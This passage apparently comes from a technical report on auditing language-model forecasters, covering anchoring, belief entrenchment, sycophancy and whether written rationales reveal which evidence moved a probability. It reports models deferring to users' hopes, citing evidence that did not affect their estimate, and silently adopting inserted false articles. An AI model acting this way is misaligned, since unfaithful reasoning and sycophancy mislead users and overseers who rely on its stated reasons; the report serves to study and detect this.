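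An average weight can also hide very different answers. When asked for the expected number of heads, Qwen3-235B repeated the proportion in the summary in 74% of its answers, with no adjustment for the 16 new tosses. Some of its other answers pooled the counts and some followed the new tosses, and the average came out at a weight of 100. Similarly, the port model's 59% share could mean that the model makes a little over half of the warranted movement on every run, or that it makes all of it on some runs and ignores the articles on the rest. The auditor has to look at the individual answers to tell which. A fix that stops the model from skipping the articles would help only in the second case.

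Most of the problem disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. With reasoning, three of the open models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. For these models, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The answer depended on the written count even when that count was wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B changed the result, the model gave the answer its miscount implied.

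The study includes three frontier models from 2026. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, gave the written-out tosses a weight of 67 to 72 and the summary 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave weights between 58 and 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of 66. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, so its performance without reasoning is unknown. On this task, at least, none of the three stayed much too close to an earlier estimate.

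But a forecasting system rarely gives the model a record it can count. The old estimate in its prompt is more like a report that the probability is 30%. The study also tested reports, using a statement from a source with a known record of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B never revised such a report when asked about the next hundred tosses, but treated it as worth 54 observations when asked about the next toss. The three frontier models treated a report as worth between 0.7 and 2.1 observations. Giving a report so little weight can be right, even when the source is reliable. Suppose that a source is right 95% of the time and otherwise uninformative. If it reports a 25% chance of heads and 12 of the next 16 tosses come up heads, the probability that the report was right falls from 95% to about 1%.

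All three frontier models kept the number when they were told to assume it. If "assume a 30% chance of a strike" appears above the articles, a model may therefore return 30% because it is following instructions.

The port model's 45% is not justified even if its earlier estimate of 30% was well founded. A likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies odds of 3 to 7 by 3, whether those odds come from ten disputes or a hundred. The amount of data behind the earlier estimate would matter if the new evidence were about the underlying rate, as the outcomes of other disputes are, but here it is news about this particular dispute, with a known likelihood ratio.

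### Numbers that should have no influence

The clearest test of anchoring uses a number that carries no information, so any movement towards it is an error. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiment, people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, and gave higher answers after seeing 65 than after seeing 10. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put similar questions to six older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, with a roulette wheel as the source of the number. He computed the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than sampling answers. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied greatly between models.

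Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own estimate. The other 40 questions each followed an unrelated sentence containing a number. For example, a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 114 came before a question about the weight of a pelican. They judged a model with half a billion parameters to be anchored on 61% of questions, the highest share, and Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode on 22%, the lowest.

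These percentages depend on how the researchers defined an anchored answer. For the higher-or-lower questions, they divided the difference between the median answers by the difference between the two anchors, and required a significant difference and a ratio above 0.4. (Human subjects typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.) If the port model's median answer were 30% after "higher or lower than 10%?" and 62% after "higher or lower than 90%?", the ratio would be 32/80, which is exactly 0.4. The anchor may also carry some information, since a reader might infer from such a question that 2,500 fjords is a plausible figure. For the slot-machine questions, the researchers required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%, but the change did not have to be towards the anchor, so some of those cases may reflect a general sensitivity to irrelevant text.

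*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) controls for this with a stricter design, which compares each slot-machine sentence with a copy that replaces the number with a string of X's of the same token length. The model chose among nine possible answers in shuffled order. All four models moved towards the anchor, but by very different amounts. A high anchor shifted the expected answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 20% of the range of options, and a low one by 14%. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, both shifts were about 4%. On a question with anchors of 15 and 49 days, 20% is nearly a week. The anchor was itself one of the nine options, which may have made it easier to choose than it would be in a free answer.

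Researchers have also looked for where in the network the earlier number, or anchor, affects the answer. One method is to run a model with and without the anchor, copy internal values from one run into the other, and record how the answer changes. Using this method on Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues found that the anchor mattered only before the middle layers, and called the effect shallow. Owusu and colleagues used a faster approximation to rank the connections between components. They also found the effect in Llama's early layers, but in Qwen they found it in the middle and later layers, so the effect is not shallow in all models.

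Low and high anchors largely work through the same connections within a model, but further training changes which connections matter. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the effect of low anchors. When Owusu and colleagues instead picked the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version's ranking, that share dropped to 29%. A developer who suppressed anchoring by altering specific connections would have to check the result again after each round of training.

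Simple remedies have mostly failed. Huang and colleagues tried several on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which initially anchored on 35% and 40% of questions, respectively. Telling the models to think carefully left them at 37% and 43%. Letting them refine their own answers raised the figures to 38% and 48%, and supplying background knowledge raised Llama's to 51%. Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations lowered the figures by about one percentage point for Llama and three for Qwen. Having the model set out a standard for its answer before giving one produced the best result, cutting Llama's figure to 25%, but it didn't help Qwen.

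The two reasoning models had the lowest shares in the main test, at 22% and 25%, and Huang and colleagues see reasoning as the most promising remedy. But GPT-4o, a large model without a reasoning mode, was only slightly higher at 27%. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. They date from 2024 and 2025, and the percentages may not hold for current models.

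### Telling anchoring from a good reason to stay

Unlike a slot-machine number, an earlier forecast usually contains useful information. For the port model, the auditor can compare revised estimates made with the old 30% forecast visible and with it hidden, keeping the articles and date the same. Suppose that over many runs the estimates average 45% with the forecast visible and 52% with it hidden. The warranted increase was 1.10 in log odds, but the model moved by only 0.65 with the forecast visible and 0.93 with it hidden. With the forecast visible, it fell short by 0.45, of which 0.28 disappeared when the forecast was hidden. The remaining 0.17 comes from giving the articles too little weight, and hiding the old forecast would not correct it.

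This comparison works because the 30% is the model's own answer to the same question, so showing it adds almost no information. Kumaran and colleagues used the same logic when they hid a model's first choice of latitude. A number from another source may well contain information, and the model can reasonably use it. If a trusted forecaster says 20%, the articles should raise the model's probability to 43%, and if the forecaster says 40%, they should raise it to 67%. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from those two answers that the model was anchored on the forecaster. When the earlier number deserves trust, anchoring means responding too weakly to later evidence.

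The price in a liquid prediction market is the most important number of this kind. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability, and in an active market it usually reflects public news quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built the Prophet Arena benchmark on such markets. Their evaluation covers 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. Every model receives the same search results, along with the latest prices and trading volumes, then gives its own probabilities and a short rationale. The researchers also score a market baseline that repeats the price as its forecast.

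In one study, the models were slower than the markets to absorb information as the outcome approached. If the prompt shows the current price, a model can match the market at that moment by copying it. A model that sees the price and does worse than this baseline has moved away from a number it should have stayed close to. An auditor who treated every forecast close to the price as evidence of anchoring would penalise the models that used the price best.

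How far the model should move from a market price depends on whether the price already reflects the evidence. Suppose a busy market puts the port strike at 30% on the day before the three articles appear. Traders don't yet have the information in the articles, so a model that receives the price and the articles should go to 56%. Now suppose the market is still at 30% a day after the articles came out. Traders have read about the vote and the mediator, and the price hasn't moved, perhaps because they had expected both. Relative to that price, the articles have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the model should stay near 30%, because going to 56% would count the same news twice.

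The auditor can test this by keeping the price and the articles fixed and changing only whether the price was recorded before or after the articles came out. A model that answers 30% in both cases is deferring to the price regardless of what information it reflects, while one that answers 56% in both is ignoring what traders already knew. A model that answers 45% when the price came first and 30% when it came later accounts for the timing but still gives new evidence too little weight. Trading volume allows a similar check, because a price based on a handful of trades may not reflect any of the news, and the model should then be more willing to move away from it. These distinctions matter for systems that give the model a market price as its prior.

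The tests in this section concern the size of a revision, and a model can fail them without favouring any answer. For example, a model that starts from calibrated estimates and always makes 59% of the warranted change in probability would pass the Martingale Score, which checks whether the earlier estimate predicts the direction of the revision.

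## Testing whether the revision favours an answer the model already prefers

Suppose a model forecasts hundreds of labour disputes, each before and after reading the news. Estimates that start below 50% usually fall, and those that start above 50% usually rise. We wouldn't expect the news to support the model's initial leaning so often, so the pattern suggests *belief entrenchment*, a tendency to move further in the direction one already leaned, whatever the evidence. A single revision, such as the port model's move from 30% to 45%, can't reveal this tendency, because the news may have justified that revision.

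### Why a Bayesian cannot predict the next revision

Before the port model reads anything, it can work out what the articles might do to its forecast. With a strike at 30%, and the frequencies of 30% and 10% for a vote together with an accepted mediator, it should expect to read about this combination with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 16%, and it would then go up to 56%. In the other 84% of cases it would go down to 25%, because the absence of the combination is mild evidence against a strike. The average of the two results is where the model started:

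$$0.16 \times 0.5625 + 0.84 \times 0.25 = 0.30$$

The same holds for any event *S* and any evidence *e*, because each product in the sum is the probability that *S* and *e* both happen:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(S\mid e) = \sum_e P(S, e) = P(S)$$

The *martingale property* holds when the expected value of the next estimate equals the present estimate. A forecaster who expects to say 35% after reading the news has reason to say 35% now.

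The property concerns the average change, not the number of rises and falls. For the port model, the expected pattern is a fall of only 5 points in 84% of cases and a rise of 26 points in the rest. An auditor who only counted rises and falls would mistake this pattern for bias.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. Over many questions, they regress the update on the prior and take the slope *M* as the score:

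$$b_{\text{posterior}} - b_{\text{prior}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

Take four questions on which a model moves away from 50%:

| Prior | Revised estimate | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The priors average 0.5. Multiplying each prior's distance from 0.5 by its update and summing the results gives 0.04. The squared distances sum to 0.20, so the slope is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. The update rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the prior. A negative slope would mean that estimates tend to move back towards the middle.

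He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains. The models forecast events from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. Of the 54 scores, 51 were positive. The mean score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions.

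These slopes are per reasoning step, so their effects can add up. If every step pushes an estimate away from 50% at the same rate, six steps at 0.037 lower a 30% estimate to about 25%, and six steps at 0.103 lower it to 14%. However, a third of the scores come from runs where the model was instructed to be one-sided. Without those, the forecasting mean falls to about 0.025, while the mean for contested opinions hardly changes.

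That instruction also serves as a check on the score, since it should raise the score. It did so in forecasting, where the scores average 0.018 with the critical instruction, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.062 with the one-sided instruction. The check failed for paper reviews. The only three negative scores in the whole set came from models told to argue for their existing belief.

Higher scores went with worse forecasts. On the line that He and colleagues fitted to the step-by-step forecasts, a setup with a score of 0 has a Brier score just under the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. At a score of 0.04, the Brier score is worse than 0.25. The link held after controlling for model, prompt, domain and reasoning technique, though they could not establish it for paper reviews alone. They describe the link as causal, but a regression across setups cannot show that.

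### What can raise or lower the score

The beliefs in this study came from GPT-4o, not from the models' own statements. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and gave a probability before the first step and after every step. Its prompt asked for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score therefore measures how the reasoning changes a reader's belief. Other judges, including two people, gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. This is better evidence for the level of the beliefs than for small changes between steps, because judges can agree on which claims are likely and still disagree on whether a paragraph raises or lowers the probability.

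The updates also came from reasoning alone, with no new articles between one belief and the next, as He and colleagues acknowledge. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models that did receive new evidence. The models searched for the best candidate among many combinations and received new measurements during the search, while another model inferred their beliefs from their reasoning. The paper found no entrenchment. The beliefs moved most at the first step, when the models first saw data, and they moved too far. So a model that becomes more convinced of an opinion through reasoning alone may still give it up when data arrive, although biochemical measurements are harder to explain away than a newspaper article.

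A score of 0 is weak evidence of good updating. A model that never changes its forecast scores 0, as do a model that settles on its answer before it reasons and the calibrated model that always moves 59% of the way. A model that adds 5 points to every forecast also has a slope of 0, though the intercept shows the shift.

Random error in the prior pushes the slope down. If a measured prior is 5 points too high by chance, the update looks 5 points too low, so high priors seem to come with falls. With a true slope *M*, a variance σ² among the true priors and an independent error variance *s*², the measured slope is

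$$\frac{M\sigma^2 - s^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

In the four-question example, σ² is 0.05. Measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 points reduces the slope from 0.2 to 0.14, and a standard deviation of 10 points reduces it to 0. The auditor can avoid most of this reduction by measuring each prior twice, using one measurement as the predictor and the other to compute the update. The errors then no longer cancel a real effect, and the slope in the 10-point case is 0.17.

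A more awkward problem is that the martingale property holds for a Bayesian's own expectations, while the auditor sees what actually happened. Suppose a model's first estimates are too timid. It says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. It then reads conclusive reports and correctly goes to 100% or 0%. Its revised estimates average 80% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the updates average +20 and −20 points for priors only 20 points apart. The slope is 2, ten times the slope in the table, for a model that learned everything perfectly. Overconfident priors have the reverse effect and can hide entrenchment. The proof in *Martingale Score* assumes that the property holds across the sampled questions, and for real questions that requires calibrated priors. The score needs no outcomes to compute, but an auditor needs some to interpret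 it. (Timid first estimates are an unlikely explanation for the forecasting results, because learning from good evidence would have made the forecasts better, not worse.)

The choice of articles matters for the same reason. If a model that leans towards predicting a strike searches for "port strike vote", it will find news that points towards a strike, and it will revise in the direction it already leaned even if it weighs every article correctly. To test how a model reads evidence, the auditor should choose the articles without reference to the model's first estimate.

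The test also needs many questions. If the standard deviation is 22 points for priors and 15 points for updates, a slope of 0.1 needs about 180 independent questions to be two standard errors from zero, and a slope of 0.037 needs about 1,300.

### Seeing its own earlier answer

A model may favour an answer merely because it gave that answer before. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B received no advice in some cases, so its confidence should have stayed the same. On average, it stayed the same when the first answer was hidden, but when that answer was visible, the model's confidence in it rose by about 21 percentage points and the model never switched to another answer.

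Simple copying of the first answer doesn't explain this. In a separate task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model then gave a different answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real first answer, so its final answer still depended on the question.

In the most informative variation, Kumaran and colleagues changed only the source of the visible answer, attributing it to another model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model departed from the first answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the effect came from the model staying consistent with its own answer, not from anchoring on any answer it saw. The experiment used two-way choices and one small model, so this explanation may not apply to forecasts,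 but the same method can be used to test them.

In the port example, the revised estimate averaged 45% with the old forecast visible and 52% with it hidden. The auditor can add a third version of the prompt that attributes the old 30% forecast to another model of similar ability. If the average rises to 52%, the model favoured its own answer. If it stays at 45%, seeing any earlier number would have lowered the estimate, and relabelling the old forecast won't help.

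A model's earlier answer can also shift its new estimate. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that intensive-care patients would need ventilation within a day, with or without its previous assessment in the prompt. Including that assessment raised the new estimates by 9.5 points on average, making 46% of them less accurate and 30% more accurate. When the researchers replaced the earlier risk with a number they chose, changing it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, although the patient's current data stayed the same. Some influence is defensible, since the model had no indication that the number was arbitrary and an earlier assessment may reflect earlier data. But a system that feeds a model its own estimates can carry a mistake forward.

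### Mirror-image evidence

Mirror-image evidence allows a more direct test than the Martingale Score because the correct size of each revision is known. The auditor prepares two pieces of evidence, one with a likelihood ratio of *k* and the other with 1/*k*, and gives each to a fresh copy of the model. The log odds should move equally far in opposite directions.

If *k* is 3 and the model in the port example starts at 30%, the two warranted estimates are 56% and 12.5%. The rise is 26 points and the fall is 17.5, but both are changes of 1.10 in log odds. Suppose the model goes to 45% on the evidence for a strike and 25% on the evidence against one. Its log odds then change by 0.65 and 0.25, so it responds 2.6 times as strongly to the evidence for a strike. Entrenchment can't explain this, because at 30% the model leaned towards a settlement. It may overweight dramatic news or favour answering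 "yes". Asking "Will the dispute end without a strike?" would separate these explanations, and repeating the test on questions where the model starts above 50% would show whether the preference depends on which answer it initially thought more likely.

It is hard to find two pieces of evidence that shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions. A strike vote and the absence of one, for example, do not. A vote occurs in 70% of the disputes that end in strikes and 20% of those that settle, so a vote multiplies the odds of a strike by 3.5 (70/20), while its absence divides them by only about 2.7 (80/30). An adviser with a stated accuracy avoids this problem. If the adviser is right 80% of the time on either answer, "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and "no" divides them by 4.

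Kumaran and colleagues used advice of this kind and found the opposite of entrenchment when the model's first answer was hidden. Advice against that answer moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem warrants, while advice in favour moved it 1.1 times as far. When the first answer was visible, confidence was already so high that they couldn't measure the effect of agreement.

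Studies of other tasks have found the opposite. *DERELAB* (2026) used reasoning problems in which a conclusion holds by default until an exception turns up, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias on default reasoning was close to zero for Qwen3-32B with extended thinking. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found lopsided updating of moral judgements in all eight models it tested, mostly when the suggested view was far from the model's own. An auditor should therefore test forecasts directly rather than rely on a general finding about confirmation bias.

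In the ventilation study, strong signs of deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while matched signs of improvement lowered it by 26. The imbalance remained after the researchers corrected for unequal room on the scale by dividing each change by the distance to 100% or to 0%. However, this correction is itself biased. A perfect Bayesian who starts at 30% and sees equally strong evidence for deterioration or improvement (*k* = 3) would use 38% of the room above or 58% of the room below, and so would seem to favour improvement. The imbalance towards deterioration was largest among the patients with the lowest earlier risk, where the correction understates it, so that part of the finding is probably stronger than it looks. Among high-risk patients, the imbalance was small and the correction's bias could account for it. The researchers also matched the size of the changes in breathing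 measurements, but a drop may be more informative than an equal rise.

Even when the signals are exact mirror images, a larger revision towards the preferred answer can have an explanation other than bias. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that someone with a strong prior who only partly trusts a source can revise more after signals that confirm the prior than after signals that contradict it. Stating the source's accuracy in the prompt and starting from moderate priors make this explanation less likely.

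### A user who states the answer they hope for

The answer a model prefers may be the user's. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of models to agree with a user more than the evidence justifies, and it can mislead even a careful reader. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a Bayesian user who mentions a theory to a chatbot. The chatbot chooses examples on the assumption that the theory is true, and the user counts them as independent evidence, becoming more confident without having learned anything.

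To test a forecast, the auditor adds "I am hoping for a strike" to one copy of the prompt and "I am hoping for a settlement" to another, and runs both with and without the articles. The user's hope is almost no evidence about what the dockworkers will do, so it should barely change the forecast. Suppose that hoping for a strike raises the port model's earlier estimate from 30% to 35% and its revised estimate from 45% to 51%. The log odds rise by about 0.23 in both cases, so the hope has moved the forecast but the model still gives the articles the same weight. If the hope had changed only the revised estimate, the model would be interpreting the articles to favour the outcome the user wants.

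A user's stated belief is harder to judge than a hope, because the user may know something relevant. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt with no opinion, a prompt in which a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and a prompt in which the user believes it. If both people have equal grounds, any extra shift in the model's probability when the user holds the belief is sycophancy. The tasks were predicting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable. With a single direct question, the extra shift was 0.07 in log odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. These shifts would change the port model's 45% to 47% and 72%, respectively.

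Atwell and colleagues also measured each model's error against its own likelihood judgments. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far towards the user's answer, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The port model's own likelihoods implied 46%, so a user who pushes it from 45% to 52% makes it less coherent, even though the push brings it closer to the exact answer of 56%. An auditor who looked only at the error could therefore miss the sycophancy or count it as a benefit.

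They tried to train away the extra movement towards the user's opinion by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra movement fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but movement towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so much of the improvement came from the model deferring to third persons as well.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested current models on 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. They filtered out prompts that contained new evidence and had other models estimate the probability that each prompt and each reply conveyed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log odds on the user's, and it should be 0 because the user's belief comes with no new evidence. In conversation, the leading models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer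 Z.ai. With a score of 28, a model that forecasts a 45% chance of a strike when the user sounds 30% sure would forecast 57% when the user sounds 70% sure.

When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, the range rose to between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. A request to "write a briefing on the coming strike" may therefore bias a forecast more than an openly stated opinion would. The exact figures call for some caution because, in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one model than on those written by another, although the ranking stayed largely the same.

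Like a Martingale Score of 0, a low sycophancy score can mean that the model is stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, which was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 was much less likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to adopt the suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the figures were 27% and 98%.

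The link between deferring to users and accepting corrections seems to be more than a correlation across models. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights selected only for their role in sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. An auditor of the port model should therefore report its response to the user's hope alongside its response to the strike vote. If an anti-sycophancy instruction removes the effect of the hope but also cuts the revision from 45% to 35%, the forecast has become less responsive to the news.

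## Testing whether the written reasoning names what moved the number

The port model's rationale attributes the rise from 30% to 45% to the dockworkers' vote and the union's old strike, and doesn't mention the mediator. An auditor can check this explanation through *evidence ablation*, which means removing one article from the prompt, running the model again, and recording any changes in the estimate and the rationale. An article has a *silent influence* when it changes the estimate but the rationale doesn't mention it.

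### Removing one source at a time

The auditor needs several runs of each prompt, because the estimate and the wording of the rationale both vary by chance. Suppose she runs the full prompt ten times, then runs three shortened prompts ten times each, and gets these results:

| Article removed | Average estimate | Rationales that credited the article when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | |
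| Strike vote | 23% | 10 of 10 |
| Profile of the president | 45% | 9 of 10 |
| Mediator | 54% | 0 of 10 |

The vote had a large effect on the estimate, and every rationale cites it as a reason. The profile had no detectable effect, yet nine rationales cite it, so the model may have added those citations to justify an estimate it reached without using the profile. The mediator article lowered the estimate by 9 points, but no rationale mentions it.

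Whether a 9-point difference is more than chance depends on the number of runs. At the noise level assumed earlier, 9 points is almost four times the standard deviation of the difference between two averages of ten runs, but only about twice with three runs per prompt. The rationales also vary between identical runs, and the auditor can measure how much by running the full prompt another ten times and comparing the two batches.

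A change in the rationale is harder to interpret than a change in the number. A model can't cite an article that is no longer there, so removing a cited article nearly always changes the text, whether or not the article affected the estimate. For example, removing the profile deletes the sentence about the old strike but leaves the forecast at 45%. The rationales written with the article present are more informative, because they show whether the model credited the article and which way it said the article moved the estimate. If the model cites the mediator as a sign that talks are failing, it has named the article but misdescribed its effect. Someone who hasn't seen the estimates should read the rationales, because a reader who knows how an article affected the number can easily read that effect into the text.

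Articles that report the same fact can completely hide each other's influence on the estimate. Suppose a second newspaper also covers the vote. Removing either report leaves the estimate at 45%, because the other still reports the vote, and the auditor might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers the estimate to 23%. She should therefore group the articles by the facts they report and remove each group together.

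The same test works in reverse, by inserting an article and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Lu and Zhang inserted misleading articles. To control for the effect of adding any text, they also tried five balanced articles per question and subtracted the effect of these from the effect of the misleading ones.

### Silent influence in a forecasting model

Sarfati and colleagues ran the removal test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B. They used 354 questions whose prompts contained at least one news article, and for each article they made a version of the prompt without it. They ran every prompt three times, averaged the stated probabilities, and compared each average with the one for the complete prompt. This gave 1,303 pairs of a question and a removed article.

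They measured how similar two pieces of reasoning were by averaging a word-overlap score and a score for matching sequences of characters. They compared the three runs of the complete prompt with one another to see how much the text varied by chance, then compared those runs with the runs that lacked the article. If similarity was lower in the second comparison, removing the article had changed the reasoning by more than it varied by chance.

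Faithful reasoning should change most when the forecast changes most. The rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.215. In 460 of the 1,303 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond chance. Sarfati and colleagues call this "stealth influence".

The 5-point cut-off is low for an average of three runs. If Eternis-Forecaster varied as much from run to run as Lu and Zhang's small forecaster, by 6 points on average, removing an article with no influence would still move the average by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. In fact, 35% of removals did. On those assumptions, roughly 280 of the 460 "influential" removals would be due to chance. When the reasoning is unaffected, the similarity score should fall below its noise floor about as often as above it, so up to 140 of these chance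 cases would look like silent influence, more than the 107 that Sarfati and colleagues found.

This shows how much the 23% depends on the model's noise level. The 107 cases weren't necessarily chance, because the noise level comes from a different system. To address the problem, an auditor can choose the influential removals on one batch of runs and measure them again on a fresh batch. Real effects will reappear, and most of the chance ones will shrink.

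The text measure can also miss cases of silent influence, because the similarity score will still fall on the "changed" side about half the time when an article truly has such an influence. Similar wording is also a poor indicator of similar reasons. "The vote makes a strike likely" and "The vote makes a strike unlikely" share five of the seven different words they contain but give opposite assessments. "Members backed industrial action, so a walkout is probable" means much the same as the first sentence but shares only the word "a" with it.

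### A probability attached to a changing answer

The questions in this experiment were open-ended, such as where a court hearing would take place. The model gave its best answer and then stated how likely that answer was to be correct, so the probability applied to whichever answer it gave rather than to a fixed event.

On a question like "How will the port dispute end?", a model might answer "a settlement, 55%" with all the articles and "a strike, 55%" with one removed. The recorded change in probability would be zero even though the answer changed. Averaging three runs can also combine probabilities given to different answers. Removing an article could easily change Eternis-Forecaster's answer, because its answers depended heavily on what the articles named. It was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they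 didn't.

The removal test therefore measures how an article affects the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and may miss some of the largest revisions. In the port example, the auditor should ask for the probability of a strike by the end of the year every time. If the question is open-ended, she should record the probability of each answer separately.

### Inserting a false article

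For the insertion test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the fabricated articles that Sarfati and colleagues inserted into the 489 prompts. Another run of the same model read the forecaster's reasoning and recorded whether the forecaster cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected it. The forecaster adopted and cited the false evidence on 81.2% of questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 12 questions, or 2.5%.

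The two percentages are measured differently, so they can't show that the model discloses the influence of false articles more often than that of real ones. The 23% is a share of the removals that moved the forecast, while the 2.5% is a share of all questions, including those where the model resisted the article. Among questions where the model adopted the false evidence, the silent share was 2.9%. The insertion test also counted a question as disclosed if any of its three runs cited the article. Counted by run, 46 of 1,227 were silent, or 3.8%.

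Even 3.8% is not comparable with 23%, because "silent" means different things in the two tests. It means that the reasoning didn't mention the article in the insertion test, but that the wording changed about as much as usual in the removal test. A rationale could cite a genuine article in only half a sentence, so that removing the article changed too little text to affect the similarity score. To compare the two kinds of evidence fairly, an auditor would remove the false article in the same way as the genuine ones and have the same reader check whether the original reasoning had credited each article.

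Merely mentioning the evidence is also a low standard for disclosure. If a model moves from 30% to 60% because of an invented report of a strike date, but lists the report among five considerations that appear equally important, its rationale cites the report but does not show how much it mattered. An auditor can detect this by removing pieces of evidence and comparing how much each removal changes the probability with how much the rationale emphasizes that evidence.

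### Reading the model's internal activations

Sarfati and colleagues trained an *activation probe*, a small classifier that uses the forecaster's internal activations to estimate whether the forecaster's answer will prove correct. Training the probe does not change the forecaster. They also checked whether the probe's estimate shifted when they removed or inserted an article.

Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the size of the shift in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability. In the removal test, the corresponding correlation for the wording of the reasoning was 0.215. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 removals with apparent silent influence, the directions matched 78.5% of the time, and the probe's estimate moved by 6.5 points on average. Sarfati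 and colleagues conclude that the probe can act as a lie detector, because it registers changes that the written reasoning omits.

The removal test already shows the auditor that the stated probability has moved. The probe adds a second measurement of that change, and its value depends on how independent the measurement is. Calling the probe a "lie detector" overstates what it does, because it doesn't show which article moved the probability, and the written reasoning's failure to mention an article isn't evidence of a lie.

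The best-calibrated version of the probe reads activations late in the model's reasoning. If the probe in the removal test also read late activations, random variation in the reasoning affects its estimates too. If a run happens to produce more reasons for confidence, both the stated probability and the probe's estimate may rise, so the two would move together even if the article had no effect. When the researchers matched silent cases with disclosed ones that had nearly the same shift in stated probability, the probe moved less in the silent cases, by 6.5 points compared with 8.8. They take this as a sign that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but the same result would be expected if more of the silent cases were random movements in the stated probability.

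Reading the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, would remove sampling noise from the probe's side of the comparison. The information already seems to be present at that point, since a probe there, given one right and one wrong answer, rates the right one as more likely about 76% of the time, roughly as often as the late version does. If removing the mediator article reliably shifts this reading, the article affected the model's internal state before the model wrote any reasoning.

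The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it had been trained on questions with known outcomes, and the stated confidence had not been adjusted using such outcomes. The two were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a separate test on mathematics problems, correcting one model's stated confidence with known outcomes gave slightly better calibration than the probe. The probe's advantage may therefore come partly from learning how overconfident the model is. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which an outside auditor rarely has for a commercial model.

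### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

Researchers can also test the role of written reasoning by preventing it. In *forced answering*, the researcher inserts an empty reasoning section so that the model must answer immediately. Sarfati and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, running each question ten times with reasoning and ten times without.

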